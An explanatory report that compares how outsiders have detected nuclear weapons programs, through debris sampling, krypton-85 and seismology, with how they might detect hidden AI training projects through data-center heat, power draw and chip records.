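# Technical detection of nuclear weapons programs compared with detecting AI projects

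## What weapons programs and AI projects leave for outsiders to observe

Technical detection means learning what another country is building from physical evidence, such as radioactive dust, ground vibrations, waste heat or satellite photographs. States have monitored one another's nuclear weapons programs this way since 1949, with some successes and some serious failures. In the past few years, researchers have begun to ask whether similar methods could reveal a large artificial intelligence (AI) project that its owner wants to keep secret. How far the comparison holds depends on what each kind of work involves and what traces of it outsiders can observe.

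### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither can be mined, so a state has to manufacture one or the other, which is harder than designing and assembling the bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives this difficulty as a main reason why inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Both are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them easier to track than most goods.

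The uranium route starts from ore. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. A chemical plant first converts the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then separates the slightly lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Older plants forced the gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), while newer ones spin it in centrifuges. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (US National Academies, 2005) gives an example in which a plant starts with 1,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. The plant might produce 4 kg of material at 90 percent, which contains 3.6 kg of the uranium-235. The other 3.5 kg remains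 in 996 kg of depleted uranium.

The plutonium route requires a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the fuel's uranium-238, the common isotope, into plutonium. Workers then remove the used fuel and reprocess it by dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can take this route without an enrichment plant.

Civilian power programs use much of the same equipment as weapons programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear material and looks for undeclared material, therefore needs a threshold for how much missing material should cause alarm. It uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. Moore (2025),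 in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures are not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often read them that way, and that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg of plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, which the agency could hardly afford.

The timing of detection matters as much as the quantity of material, because an observer who notices a program only after the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is in metal form has about a week's warning. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state needs 7 to 10 days to turn that metal into bomb components, one to three months if the plutonium is still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts from low-enriched uranium.

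### The steps of an AI project

An AI developer first acquires chips, usually graphics processors or similar designs made for AI. The chips go into a data center, a building or campus that supplies them with electricity and removes their heat. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a research collection from an institute that tracks the industry.

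The next step is training, which uses an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust the numbers that make up a model, called its weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to do things such as solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The finished weights are a file that anyone with access can copy.

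Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent leading model took around 10²⁶ FLOP. If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, that many would take 400 million years. Some strong models need less. Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP.

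To compare sites with different hardware, researchers convert everything to H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that draws roughly 1 kW with its server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the conversion:

H100-equivalents = peak operations per second of all chips ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 100 MW, would perform 10²⁶ operations in six days at peak speed. Real runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

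Developers then test what the model can do and run it for users, who may be millions of customers or only the developer's own staff. Running a model is called inference.

### What each step gives off

The table pairs these steps with their emissions, and an empty cell means outsiders have nothing to sense. Most of the nuclear entries follow the National Academies. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists visible equipment, heat, power use, customs records and payments as things a foreign government could monitor. Ostrovsky adds exhaust, citing a rise in nitrogen dioxide levels in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed gas turbines at a data center there.

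| Project | Step | What it gives off | How far away outsiders can sense it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Mining and milling uranium | Pits, mills, waste heaps | From orbit |
| Nuclear | Converting uranium to hexafluoride | Airborne uranium particles | Downwind, at an uncertain distance |
| Nuclear | Enriching by gaseous diffusion | Huge buildings, heat, power draw | From orbit |
| Nuclear | Enriching by centrifuge | Particles, 0.01 to 1 gram of highly enriched uranium a year | In and around the plant |
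| Nuclear | Running a plutonium reactor | Waste heat | From orbit, in infrared |
| Nuclear | Reprocessing used fuel | Krypton-85 gas | Over 100 km downwind in good conditions |
| Nuclear | Assembling and storing weapons | Neutrons and gamma rays | About 100 m, less with shielding |
| Nuclear | Testing a weapon | Seismic and sound waves, radioactive debris | Thousands of kilometers |
| AI | Acquiring chips | Customs and payment records | Any distance, for whoever obtains the records |
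| AI | Building a data center | Cleared land, cooling units, generators, substation | From orbit |
| AI | Powering a data center | Heat, power draw, turbine exhaust | Heat from orbit, power on the grid, exhaust nearby |
| AI | Training a model | A share of the site's heat and power draw | From orbit, mixed with the site's other work |
| AI | Testing a model | | |
| AI | Running it for users | Heat, power draw, a public service | Anywhere, by using the service |
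| AI | Running it in-house | A share of the site's heat and power draw | From orbit, mixed with the site's other work |

Some of these ranges are optimistic. The krypton-85 figure goes back to a 1999 study in which an IAEA group scaled down the emissions of Britain's Sellafield plant and assumed a continuous sampler and stable air. Kalinowski, Sartorius and colleagues (2004) used measurements from weekly air samples taken at five distances from the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in West Germany between 1985 and 1988. For a plant separating 4 kg of plutonium a week, the detection rate was 80 to 90 percent within a kilometer, 70 percent at 5 km, 40 percent at 39 km and 15 percent at 130 km. That output is 26 significant quantities a year, far more than a small secret plant would need to produce. The International Panel on Fissile Materials adds that decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85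 in the atmosphere that a small plant's release is hard to pick out at a distance.

Centrifuge plants are the hardest for outsiders to detect. The National Academies estimated that a plant producing ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium a year would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square meters of floor and only 300 kW of electricity, much like an ordinary large commercial building. A reactor producing ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 MW of heat, as much as a small city. AI data centers are more like the reactor in their energy use. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW, and a 50 MW site draws more than 150 times as much power as the centrifuge plant.

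Nuclear programs leave more specific evidence than AI projects do. Krypton-85 in the air points to dissolved reactor fuel, and a particle of 90 percent uranium-235 points to an enrichment plant. Heat from a data center shows that computers are running, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The difference is greatest during testing, when a nuclear program is easiest to detect and an AI project is hardest, since its results appear only on the developer's own machines. Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can observe AI progress in other ways.

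### Finding, identifying, measuring and judging intent

"Detecting a program" can mean finding a site, identifying what happens there, measuring how much it produces, or judging what its owner intends. An observer who can do one of these may not be able to do the next.

A site is hardest to find when it is small and leaks little. In 2005 the National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably detect secret centrifuge plants over large areas at reasonable cost. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) proposed looking instead for the conversion plants that feed the centrifuges, because escaping uranium hexafluoride forms particles that drift on the wind. The proposal relied on coarse estimates of what a small plant would release. According to the review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, no government or agency had deployed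 a robust environmental detection system as of 2016, partly because of cost and partly because simple countermeasures might defeat it.

AI data centers are easier to find, though the public evidence overstates how easily outsiders could find a hidden one. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It gets its leads largely from company announcements, news reports and older databases, then checks them against satellite images. A state hiding a data center would try to suppress those leads. It could also put the building underground or pump the heat into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues describe.

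A site is much easier to identify at close range. Inspectors wipe surfaces inside a nuclear plant with filter paper, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the dust. The results can show whether anyone enriched uranium there above a given level, or roughly when someone separated plutonium. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish it from a warehouse or factory. But who rents the chips inside, and how many they rent, often remains secret.

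Measurement leaves a margin of error even when the owner helps. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and in 1993 opened its records to the IAEA. Inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day and matched it to the declared stock to within 25 kg, about 5 percent of the total and close to one significant quantity. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power supply to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. That is respectable for work done from outside, but the estimates cover only capacity. Inferring how much compute was used for one model, and then what that model can do, adds uncertainty that photographs cannot remove.

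Instruments give little help in determining intent. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army. When the IAEA plans inspections, it maps the technically plausible paths by which a state could acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material, and explicitly does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them.

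### Watching alone and checking an agreement

A state can do part of this monitoring without the other state's cooperation, using satellites, sensors and other equipment known in diplomacy as national technical means. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers and financial intelligence. States can also learn about each other's programs from spies, defectors and cyber espionage.

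Verification means checking whether parties keep an agreement. States declare their nuclear sites, and inspectors apply safeguards (accounting, inspection and surveillance) to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Access lets inspectors take sensitive measurements, but they need to know where to go. As Baker recounts, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors therefore depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. Wasil and colleagues see a similar division for AI. Satellites may reveal an unauthorized data center, but detecting a forbidden training run inside a known one probably requires access and chips that log their own activity.

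The two groups who draw the nuclear comparison apply it to different problems, one to deterrence and the other to treaties. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken AI chips to uranium, a comparison that raises its own accounting problems. They argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking data centers. For that threat to work, rivals must recognize the project in time and without its owner's help, and a data center they misread could become a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count surveillance of rival projects among the problems that have no purely technical fix. Baker, and Wasil and colleagues, write about treaties, so they can assume some access. Baker is fairly optimistic that preparation would reduce the main foreseeable difficulties to ones that nuclear arms control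 has already managed. The difficulty for treaties is undeclared sites, since an overlooked data center could let a treaty partner cheat.

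## The Soviet Union, 1949: radioactive debris in the air

In 1949 the United States had no arms agreement with the Soviet Union and no inspectors on Soviet territory, but it could sample the air that blew out of the country. On 29 August the Soviet Union secretly tested its first nuclear weapon at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents on the episode, thinks the announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the United States was monitoring for nuclear tests.

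### An underfunded network

Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in April 1947 for continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere, and found that nobody was doing it. That September the army chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. His order came with no money and no stated priority, according to *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966), an account by Northrup and Rock for a classified journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Americans named the Soviet test "Joe-1" after Stalin. By August 1948 a secret Air Force unit, AFOAT-1 (Air Force Office of Atomic Energy-1), had the job, and Doyle Northrup became its technical director.

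Many experts doubted that the unit could succeed. In December 1947 a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that suitable techniques existed or could exist. Oppenheimer expected a bomb exploded high in the air to leave particles too few and too small to collect. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a young Boston maker of radiation instruments, calculated in March 1948 that the vaporized bomb would condense into larger particles as it cooled. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right, when filters thousands of miles away picked up enough debris to analyze, including tiny metal spheres.

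AFOAT-1 remained short of money. It asked for $30 million for research in the 1949 fiscal year, but the Defense Department's Research and Development Board cut this first to $12 million and then to $6 million. The board's atomic energy committee, also led by Oppenheimer at first, supported debris sampling and some seismic studies but refused to pay for more work on sound waves. Official forecasts that the first Soviet bomb was years away probably weakened AFOAT-1's case for funding. AFOAT-1 still had an interim network running routinely by the spring of 1949, a few months before the Soviet test.

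### Alert 112

On 3 September a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson air base in Alaska. Every three hours its crew had to depressurize the plane and put a fresh sheet of filter paper in a holder, but they did not know about the detection mission.

Technicians in Alaska measured 85 counts per minute on a sheet that had spent three hours at 18,000 feet. A companion sheet from the same flight gave 153. The alert threshold was 50, lowered from 100 on 1 August, so the first sheet would not have triggered an alert five weeks earlier. This was the network's 112th alert, and staff had traced the previous 111 to causes such as volcanoes, earthquakes and shifts in natural radioactivity.

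The way the counts fell over the following hours pointed to fresh fission products, the lighter radioactive atoms left when uranium or plutonium splits. Staff at the Washington center found this hard to believe. Northrup and Rock recall a chart there from Friday's intelligence briefing that gave 1951 as the earliest possible year for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely.

AFOAT-1 needed more samples, partly to learn whether the plane had met the front or the tail of a radioactive cloud. Between 3 and 16 September the Air Force flew 92 special missions, covering the area from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. The planes collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts per minute. The US government also warned the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland. British planes found debris there too, and Burr notes that their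 next routine flight was not due until 14 September. In a separate project, the US Navy found fission products in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington.

While the scientists were analyzing the debris, the network nearly lost its funding. A study panel appointed that spring recommended cutting AFOAT-1's budget below the amount already committed. By 16 September the Research and Development Board had approved the cut and ordered a halt to further spending. AFOAT-1 persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order because of the debris analysis.

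### Dating an explosion from its debris

A nuclear explosion creates dozens of radioactive isotopes at almost the same instant. Each isotope has its own half-life, the time in which half its atoms decay, so the mixture changes predictably. Tracerlab's chemists dissolved the filters, separated elements such as barium, zirconium, molybdenum and cerium, and measured the radioactivity of each.

Two isotopes are enough to show the method. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 12.8 days and zirconium-95 about 64 days. Suppose, for simplicity, that an explosion produces equal numbers of both atoms. After t days the ratio between them is:

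barium ÷ zirconium = 2^(−t/12.8) ÷ 2^(−t/64) = 2^(−t/16)

The ratio therefore halves every 16 days.

| Days since the explosion | Barium-140 atoms | Zirconium-95 atoms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 16 | 420 | 841 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 177 | 707 | 0.25 |

If chemists found a ratio of 0.5 on 14 September, they would date the explosion to 29 August. The amount of debris on the filter would not affect the date, because twice as much debris would contain twice as many atoms of both isotopes. The chemists would still need the true starting ratio, since real explosions do not produce the two isotopes in exactly equal numbers. Tracerlab calibrated its measurements with material that Los Alamos had irradiated for the purpose.

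Using several pairs of isotopes also helps to rule out a reactor accident. Debris from a bomb should give the same date for every pair, but a reactor produces fission products continuously, so different pairs give different dates. Under the same simple assumptions, fuel from a reactor that had run for a year would appear to be about 37 days old when dated by its barium and zirconium, but nearly four months old when dated by its zirconium-95 and cerium-144, which has a half-life of 285 days.

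Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the Soviet explosion to midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was an hour before the actual time. The official conclusion was more cautious and placed the explosion between 27 and 30 August. Los Alamos, working independently, said only that the fission products were probably a month old or less.

### Finding the place and the type of bomb

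Meteorologists traced the winds backward from the points where planes had met the cloud. A later study of radiation doses in Kazakhstan, *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout*, lists a cloud top of 8.7 km and an average wind of 47 km per hour for this test. At that speed, air would take about five days to travel the roughly 5,500 km to the sea east of Kamchatka, where the plane collected its sample. That fits the dates, although winds vary along such a route.

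The wind data were much less useful for locating the explosion. A review panel under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, could place it only over Asia between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a span of more than a third of the way around the globe. AFOAT-1 ranked the area around Semipalatinsk as one of the less likely sites, according to Burr in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System*. Acoustic detection, whose research budget the board had refused to expand, later provided the location. Analysts went back over recordings of low-frequency sound, found weak signals at two stations, and used them to identify Semipalatinsk as the site and estimate a yield of about 20 kilotons.

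AFOAT-1 also concluded from the debris that the device was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together for an instant longer. This design resembled that of the first American plutonium bombs. Neptunium-239 forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so the large amount in the debris showed that the bomb contained ordinary uranium as well as its explosive core. Navy chemists later separated plutonium from the Alaskan rainwater, and its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

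Bush's panel, which included Oppenheimer, endorsed the finding on 20 September. Officials met on 23 September to settle the wording of an announcement. Some wanted a few more days of analysis, but a telephone call warning that news of the test was about to leak ended the discussion. Truman did not explain how the United States knew, but the Soviets soon found out from Kim Philby, their agent in the British embassy in Washington. Knowing the method did little to help them hide tests in the open air.

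A preliminary analysis of debris from the second Soviet test, in September 1951, missed the uranium-235 in the weapon and got the date wrong by a day. In 1953 American scientists worked out from debris that a Soviet thermonuclear device had alternating layers of uranium and lithium deuteride. They also concluded that it had a single stage, unlike the far more powerful two-stage design that the United States had tested the year before. Laboratories used similar methods on debris from China's first test in 1964. By then the superpowers had agreed to test only underground, where little debris escapes. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1965 US estimate whose judgments of Soviet weapon technology still rested almost entirely on tests up to 1962.

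### A forecast nearly four years out

The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), dated 1 July, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Its analysts thought the earliest possible date was mid-1951 if the Soviets were using only one method of making fissile material. A year earlier, the CIA had also named mid-1953 and called mid-1950 remotely possible. On 20 September, the day Bush's panel confirmed the explosion, CIA analysts who had not heard about it issued a paper that repeated the 1953 date. The agency's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is true only if one counts from mid-1950.

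*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became more precise but less accurate over time. In October 1946 the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953. They then moved toward the later date, mainly because prewar geological surveys led them to believe that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. They also used the American project to estimate how long each step would take. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946, and they also had information from spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

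The CIA had evidence against its assumption about ore. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and nobody could name another use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of it going to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

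The analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they acknowledged that the shipments seemed to show two plutonium reactors under construction. But they thought Soviet ore reserves were too small to support such a project, so they concluded that it was going badly. They could instead have doubted their estimate of the reserves. Steury also finds that the CIA's analytical office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb.

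AFOAT-1's planes could not correct the forecast, because their filters caught particles from explosions. A reactor in normal operation produces no cloud of such particles, and the krypton-85 released in reprocessing is a gas that passes through filter paper. There was also little time to detect production. In *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), the CIA judged that the first large Soviet reactor probably started in 1948 and that production reached a significant scale only in the spring and summer of 1949.

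Soviet planners had also designed the plutonium complex to escape notice. Bukharin quotes a 1945 letter in which the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, urged building it beside a lake, because a site with less water would need cooling towers, whose steam would reveal its location. The Soviets built the complex at Ozersk in the Urals, in a closed city that appeared on no map.

The Soviet tests gave little information about how much the Soviets were producing. When officials asked in October 1951 whether the second explosion changed the overall assessment, the CIA's *Soviet Atomic Energy Estimate* (1951) replied that the preliminary evidence gave no reason to revise it.

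### Krypton-85 and Soviet plutonium

AFOAT-1 and the Atomic Energy Commission began using krypton-85 to track plutonium production between tests. Fission produces this gas in a roughly fixed proportion and also supplies the neutrons that make plutonium. About 99 percent of the gas stays inside the fuel until reprocessing, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *85Kr (krypton-85)*. Because the gas is chemically inert and has a half-life of 10.76 years, most of what a reprocessing plant releases is still in the air years later.

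An analyst first estimates the world's total releases from air measurements, correcting for decay, and then subtracts the releases from nuclear tests and from reprocessing plants outside the Soviet Union. The remainder is the Soviet share, which the analyst can convert into an amount of plutonium.

Albright, Levi and von Hippel published such a calculation, using open data, in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons* (1985). They found that the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States through 1984. They estimated the US stockpile of weapons plutonium at about 100 tonnes from the recorded heat output of American reactors, and inferred that the Soviet stockpile was roughly comparable. The inference assumes that most of the Soviet gas came from making weapons plutonium, as in the United States. The inference held up fairly well. In 1989 Evgeniy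 Mikerin, the official responsible for Soviet production of nuclear materials, told American visitors that his country had made slightly more weapons plutonium than theirs had.

This method suits large arsenals, but its margin of error is too wide to detect a country's first bomb. The same three researchers later estimated Soviet releases by the end of 1983 at 60 megacuries, plus or minus 10, an uncertainty of about a sixth. For a stockpile of 100 tonnes, that would be about 17 tonnes, or some 2,000 significant quantities.

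Much of the uncertainty came from subtracting other countries' contributions. In 1951 AFOAT-1 was already considering exchanging data with Britain and Canada to account for their plutonium production, and France's program later added another source. American output was a problem from the start. Turkevich, Winsberg and colleagues (1997) report in *The radioactivity of atmospheric krypton in 1949–1950* that krypton's long-lived radioactivity rose from under 5 decays per minute per liter in the mid-1940s to around 100 by the end of the decade. Most of the increase must have come from American plants, which had been separating plutonium since the war.

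The uneven mixing of krypton-85 in the atmosphere was another difficulty. In a 1951 review, the Defense Department complained that too little was known about how the gas spreads. Nearly all the sources are in the northern hemisphere, and *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment* reports levels there up to about 20 percent higher than in the south. A few samples from one region could therefore mislead an analyst about the world total. The United States gathered more samples by flying high-altitude U-2 planes, sending sampling flights from Argentina and putting refrigerator-sized collectors in its embassies, sometimes without telling the host government.

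Krypton-85 was no use for tracking enriched uranium, because enrichment plants do not split atoms. In 1954 the CIA estimated Soviet reactor power at 900 to 1,200 megawatts, but described its lack of evidence on enrichment as one of the most serious gaps in its knowledge. By 1964 analysts knew where the enrichment plants were and could estimate their power supply from photographs and studies of the electric grid, but they still judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. Bukharin reports that the Soviets had opened a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk in 1957 and were running a full industrial plant there by 1964.

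## Underground tests: telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion deep enough underground traps nearly all of its radioactive debris, the kind of evidence that revealed the first Soviet bomb. On 19 September 1957, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, 900 feet beneath a mesa in Nevada. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*, this was the first contained underground nuclear explosion, and the laboratory announced it in advance so that seismic stations across the United States and Canada could try to record it.

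The physicists Brown and Bethe saw that containing a nuclear test underground, a technique for eliminating fallout, might also be the best way to hide it. A contained explosion sends out no electromagnetic pulse or radioactivity, and any sound it makes is too distorted to recognize a few hundred miles away, so the only signal left to detect is the shaking of the ground. To prove that a nuclear explosion caused a tremor, they wrote, someone would have to find the radioactive residue underground and sample it.

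### The argument over inspections

Scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out whether they could detect violations of a test ban. They proposed a network of 160 to 170 land stations, plus some ships, and thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. They based this estimate on little besides the Rainier test. American underground tests that autumn gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed. A 5-kiloton explosion therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are far more common.

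Under a complete test ban, inspectors would have had to visit the sites of tremors that the instruments could not explain. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three at most. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of a complete ban to this disagreement. The 1963 treaty instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground testing stayed legal. The treaty left each side to check the other by national technical means.

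The US government had meanwhile started a research program, Vela Uniform, under its Advanced Research Projects Agency. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes the policy behind the program, which was to sign a test ban only if an effective control system could police it. The program paid for about 120 standardized seismic stations around the world.

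Better recordings soon disproved some confident predictions. In theory, an explosion should produce almost no waves that shake the ground sideways, but in the early 1960s seismologists found that some explosions produced strong ones. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, seismologists came to give little weight to methods based on theory alone until they had tested them on recordings of real explosions and earthquakes.

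### How an explosion shakes the ground

Compressional waves, or P waves, push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, and they arrive first. Shear waves move it from side to side. Both travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the outside.

An underground explosion presses outward on the rock almost equally in every direction, so it sends out mainly P waves, and the first movement at every station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, which produces mostly shear waves, with P waves at about a fifth of their level. The first P-wave movement is a push in some directions and a pull in others. A clear initial pull therefore points to an earthquake, though background noise often hides it in small events.

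Seismologists can rule out most events as explosions by their depth and location, before comparing their seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in implausible places. The deepest nuclear test had been about 2.5 km down, so an event confidently located below 15 km had to be an earthquake. The cutoff is much deeper than any test because depth estimates are uncertain.

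For the rest, the most reliable method compares two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude measures P waves that vibrate about once a second:

body-wave magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + B

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds (in nanometers), T is the time one vibration takes (in seconds), and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so one more unit of magnitude means ten times as much movement. Surface-wave magnitude uses a similar formula for slow waves that take about 20 seconds per vibration. A fault is much larger than the cavity around a bomb and generates longer waves, so an earthquake usually has a larger surface-wave magnitude than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. When seismologists plot one magnitude against the other, earthquakes and explosions form separate groups.

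The comparison becomes harder for small events because distant stations often cannot pick up the surface waves below a body-wave magnitude of about 4.5. Seismologists can instead compare other waves recorded at closer stations. Tibi did this for North Korea in *Discrimination of seismic events (2006-2020) in North Korea Using P/Lg amplitude ratios*, using the ratio of the amplitude of P waves to that of Lg waves, which travel through the crust.

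Mining explosions pose a different problem from earthquakes because a chemical explosion, like a nuclear one, pushes outward from a point. However, single industrial blasts above a kiloton are rare. Mines usually set off large blasts as a series of charges about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognizable pattern in the seismic signal.

Two recordings from Norway show how well the method can work when nobody tries to muffle the explosion. In July 1985, a group of linked sensors there recorded a Soviet test of only 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise. Another Soviet test, of about half a kiloton, came roughly a minute after a large earthquake. It was invisible on the standard recording but stood out clearly once analysts filtered out the slow waves.

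The method works because a bomb, unlike an earthquake, releases its energy instantly from a single point. An AI training run produces no comparable burst of energy.

### From magnitude to yield

The energy of an explosion, its yield, follows from a simple relationship:

magnitude = a + b log(yield)

Seismologists find a and b from explosions whose yields they know. The US government kept its own constants classified, but others have published theirs. One set, for hard rock or rock below the water table, has a = 4.48 and b = 0.79, with yield in kilotons. It describes conditions at Shagan River, part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Turning the formula around gives:

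yield = 10^((magnitude − 4.48) ÷ 0.79)

North Korea has declared six nuclear tests, the first on 9 October 2006 and the latest on 3 September 2017. International monitoring stations measured body-wave magnitudes of 4.1 for the first and 6.1 for the latest. The formula gives yields of 0.33 kilotons and about 112 kilotons, respectively.

These figures depend on the assumption that North Korean rock transmits seismic waves as well as the rock at Shagan River. US analysts had made a similar assumption when they applied the Nevada formula to Soviet tests, and they overestimated the yields. The Nevada site lies above unusually hot rock that absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, whereas the cold, solid rock in Kazakhstan transmits it well.

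This mattered because the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit, but so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods. Random error would produce that pattern even if both sides complied. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion from close by at its test site, and they ratified the treaty in 1990 with stronger checks.

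Nobody outside North Korea has calibrated its test site that way. The last column of the table shows what happens if the local rock absorbs more energy and lowers every magnitude by 0.3, an illustrative figure.

| Test | Body-wave magnitude | Yield if rock is like Shagan River | Yield if magnitudes read 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.33 kilotons | 0.79 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 112 kilotons | 269 kilotons |

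A small shift in magnitude multiplies the yield by 2.4. The signal also depends on the depth of the explosion and the contact between the bomb and the surrounding rock, especially for a test as small as the first one. The ratio between the two yields is more certain, because an error in *a* changes both by the same factor. The later test comes out about 340 times as powerful in both columns.

Yield estimates have improved slowly. Burr cites a 1957 briefing in which American officials told Canada that their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, and the US government still gave that figure in 1986. The Office of Technology Assessment thought newer methods could reduce the uncertainty for large Soviet tests to a factor of about 1.5, and that calibration could reduce it to about 1.3, the level seismologists achieved in Nevada.

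### A network that many states share

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an International Monitoring System. The system combines four ways of detecting an explosion:

| Stations | Number in the treaty | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, primary | 50 | Waves in the ground, sent continuously |
| Seismic, auxiliary | 120 | Waves in the ground, to refine the location and size of events |
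| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The treaty's monitoring network totals 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories. The treaty's organization had certified 307 of them by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

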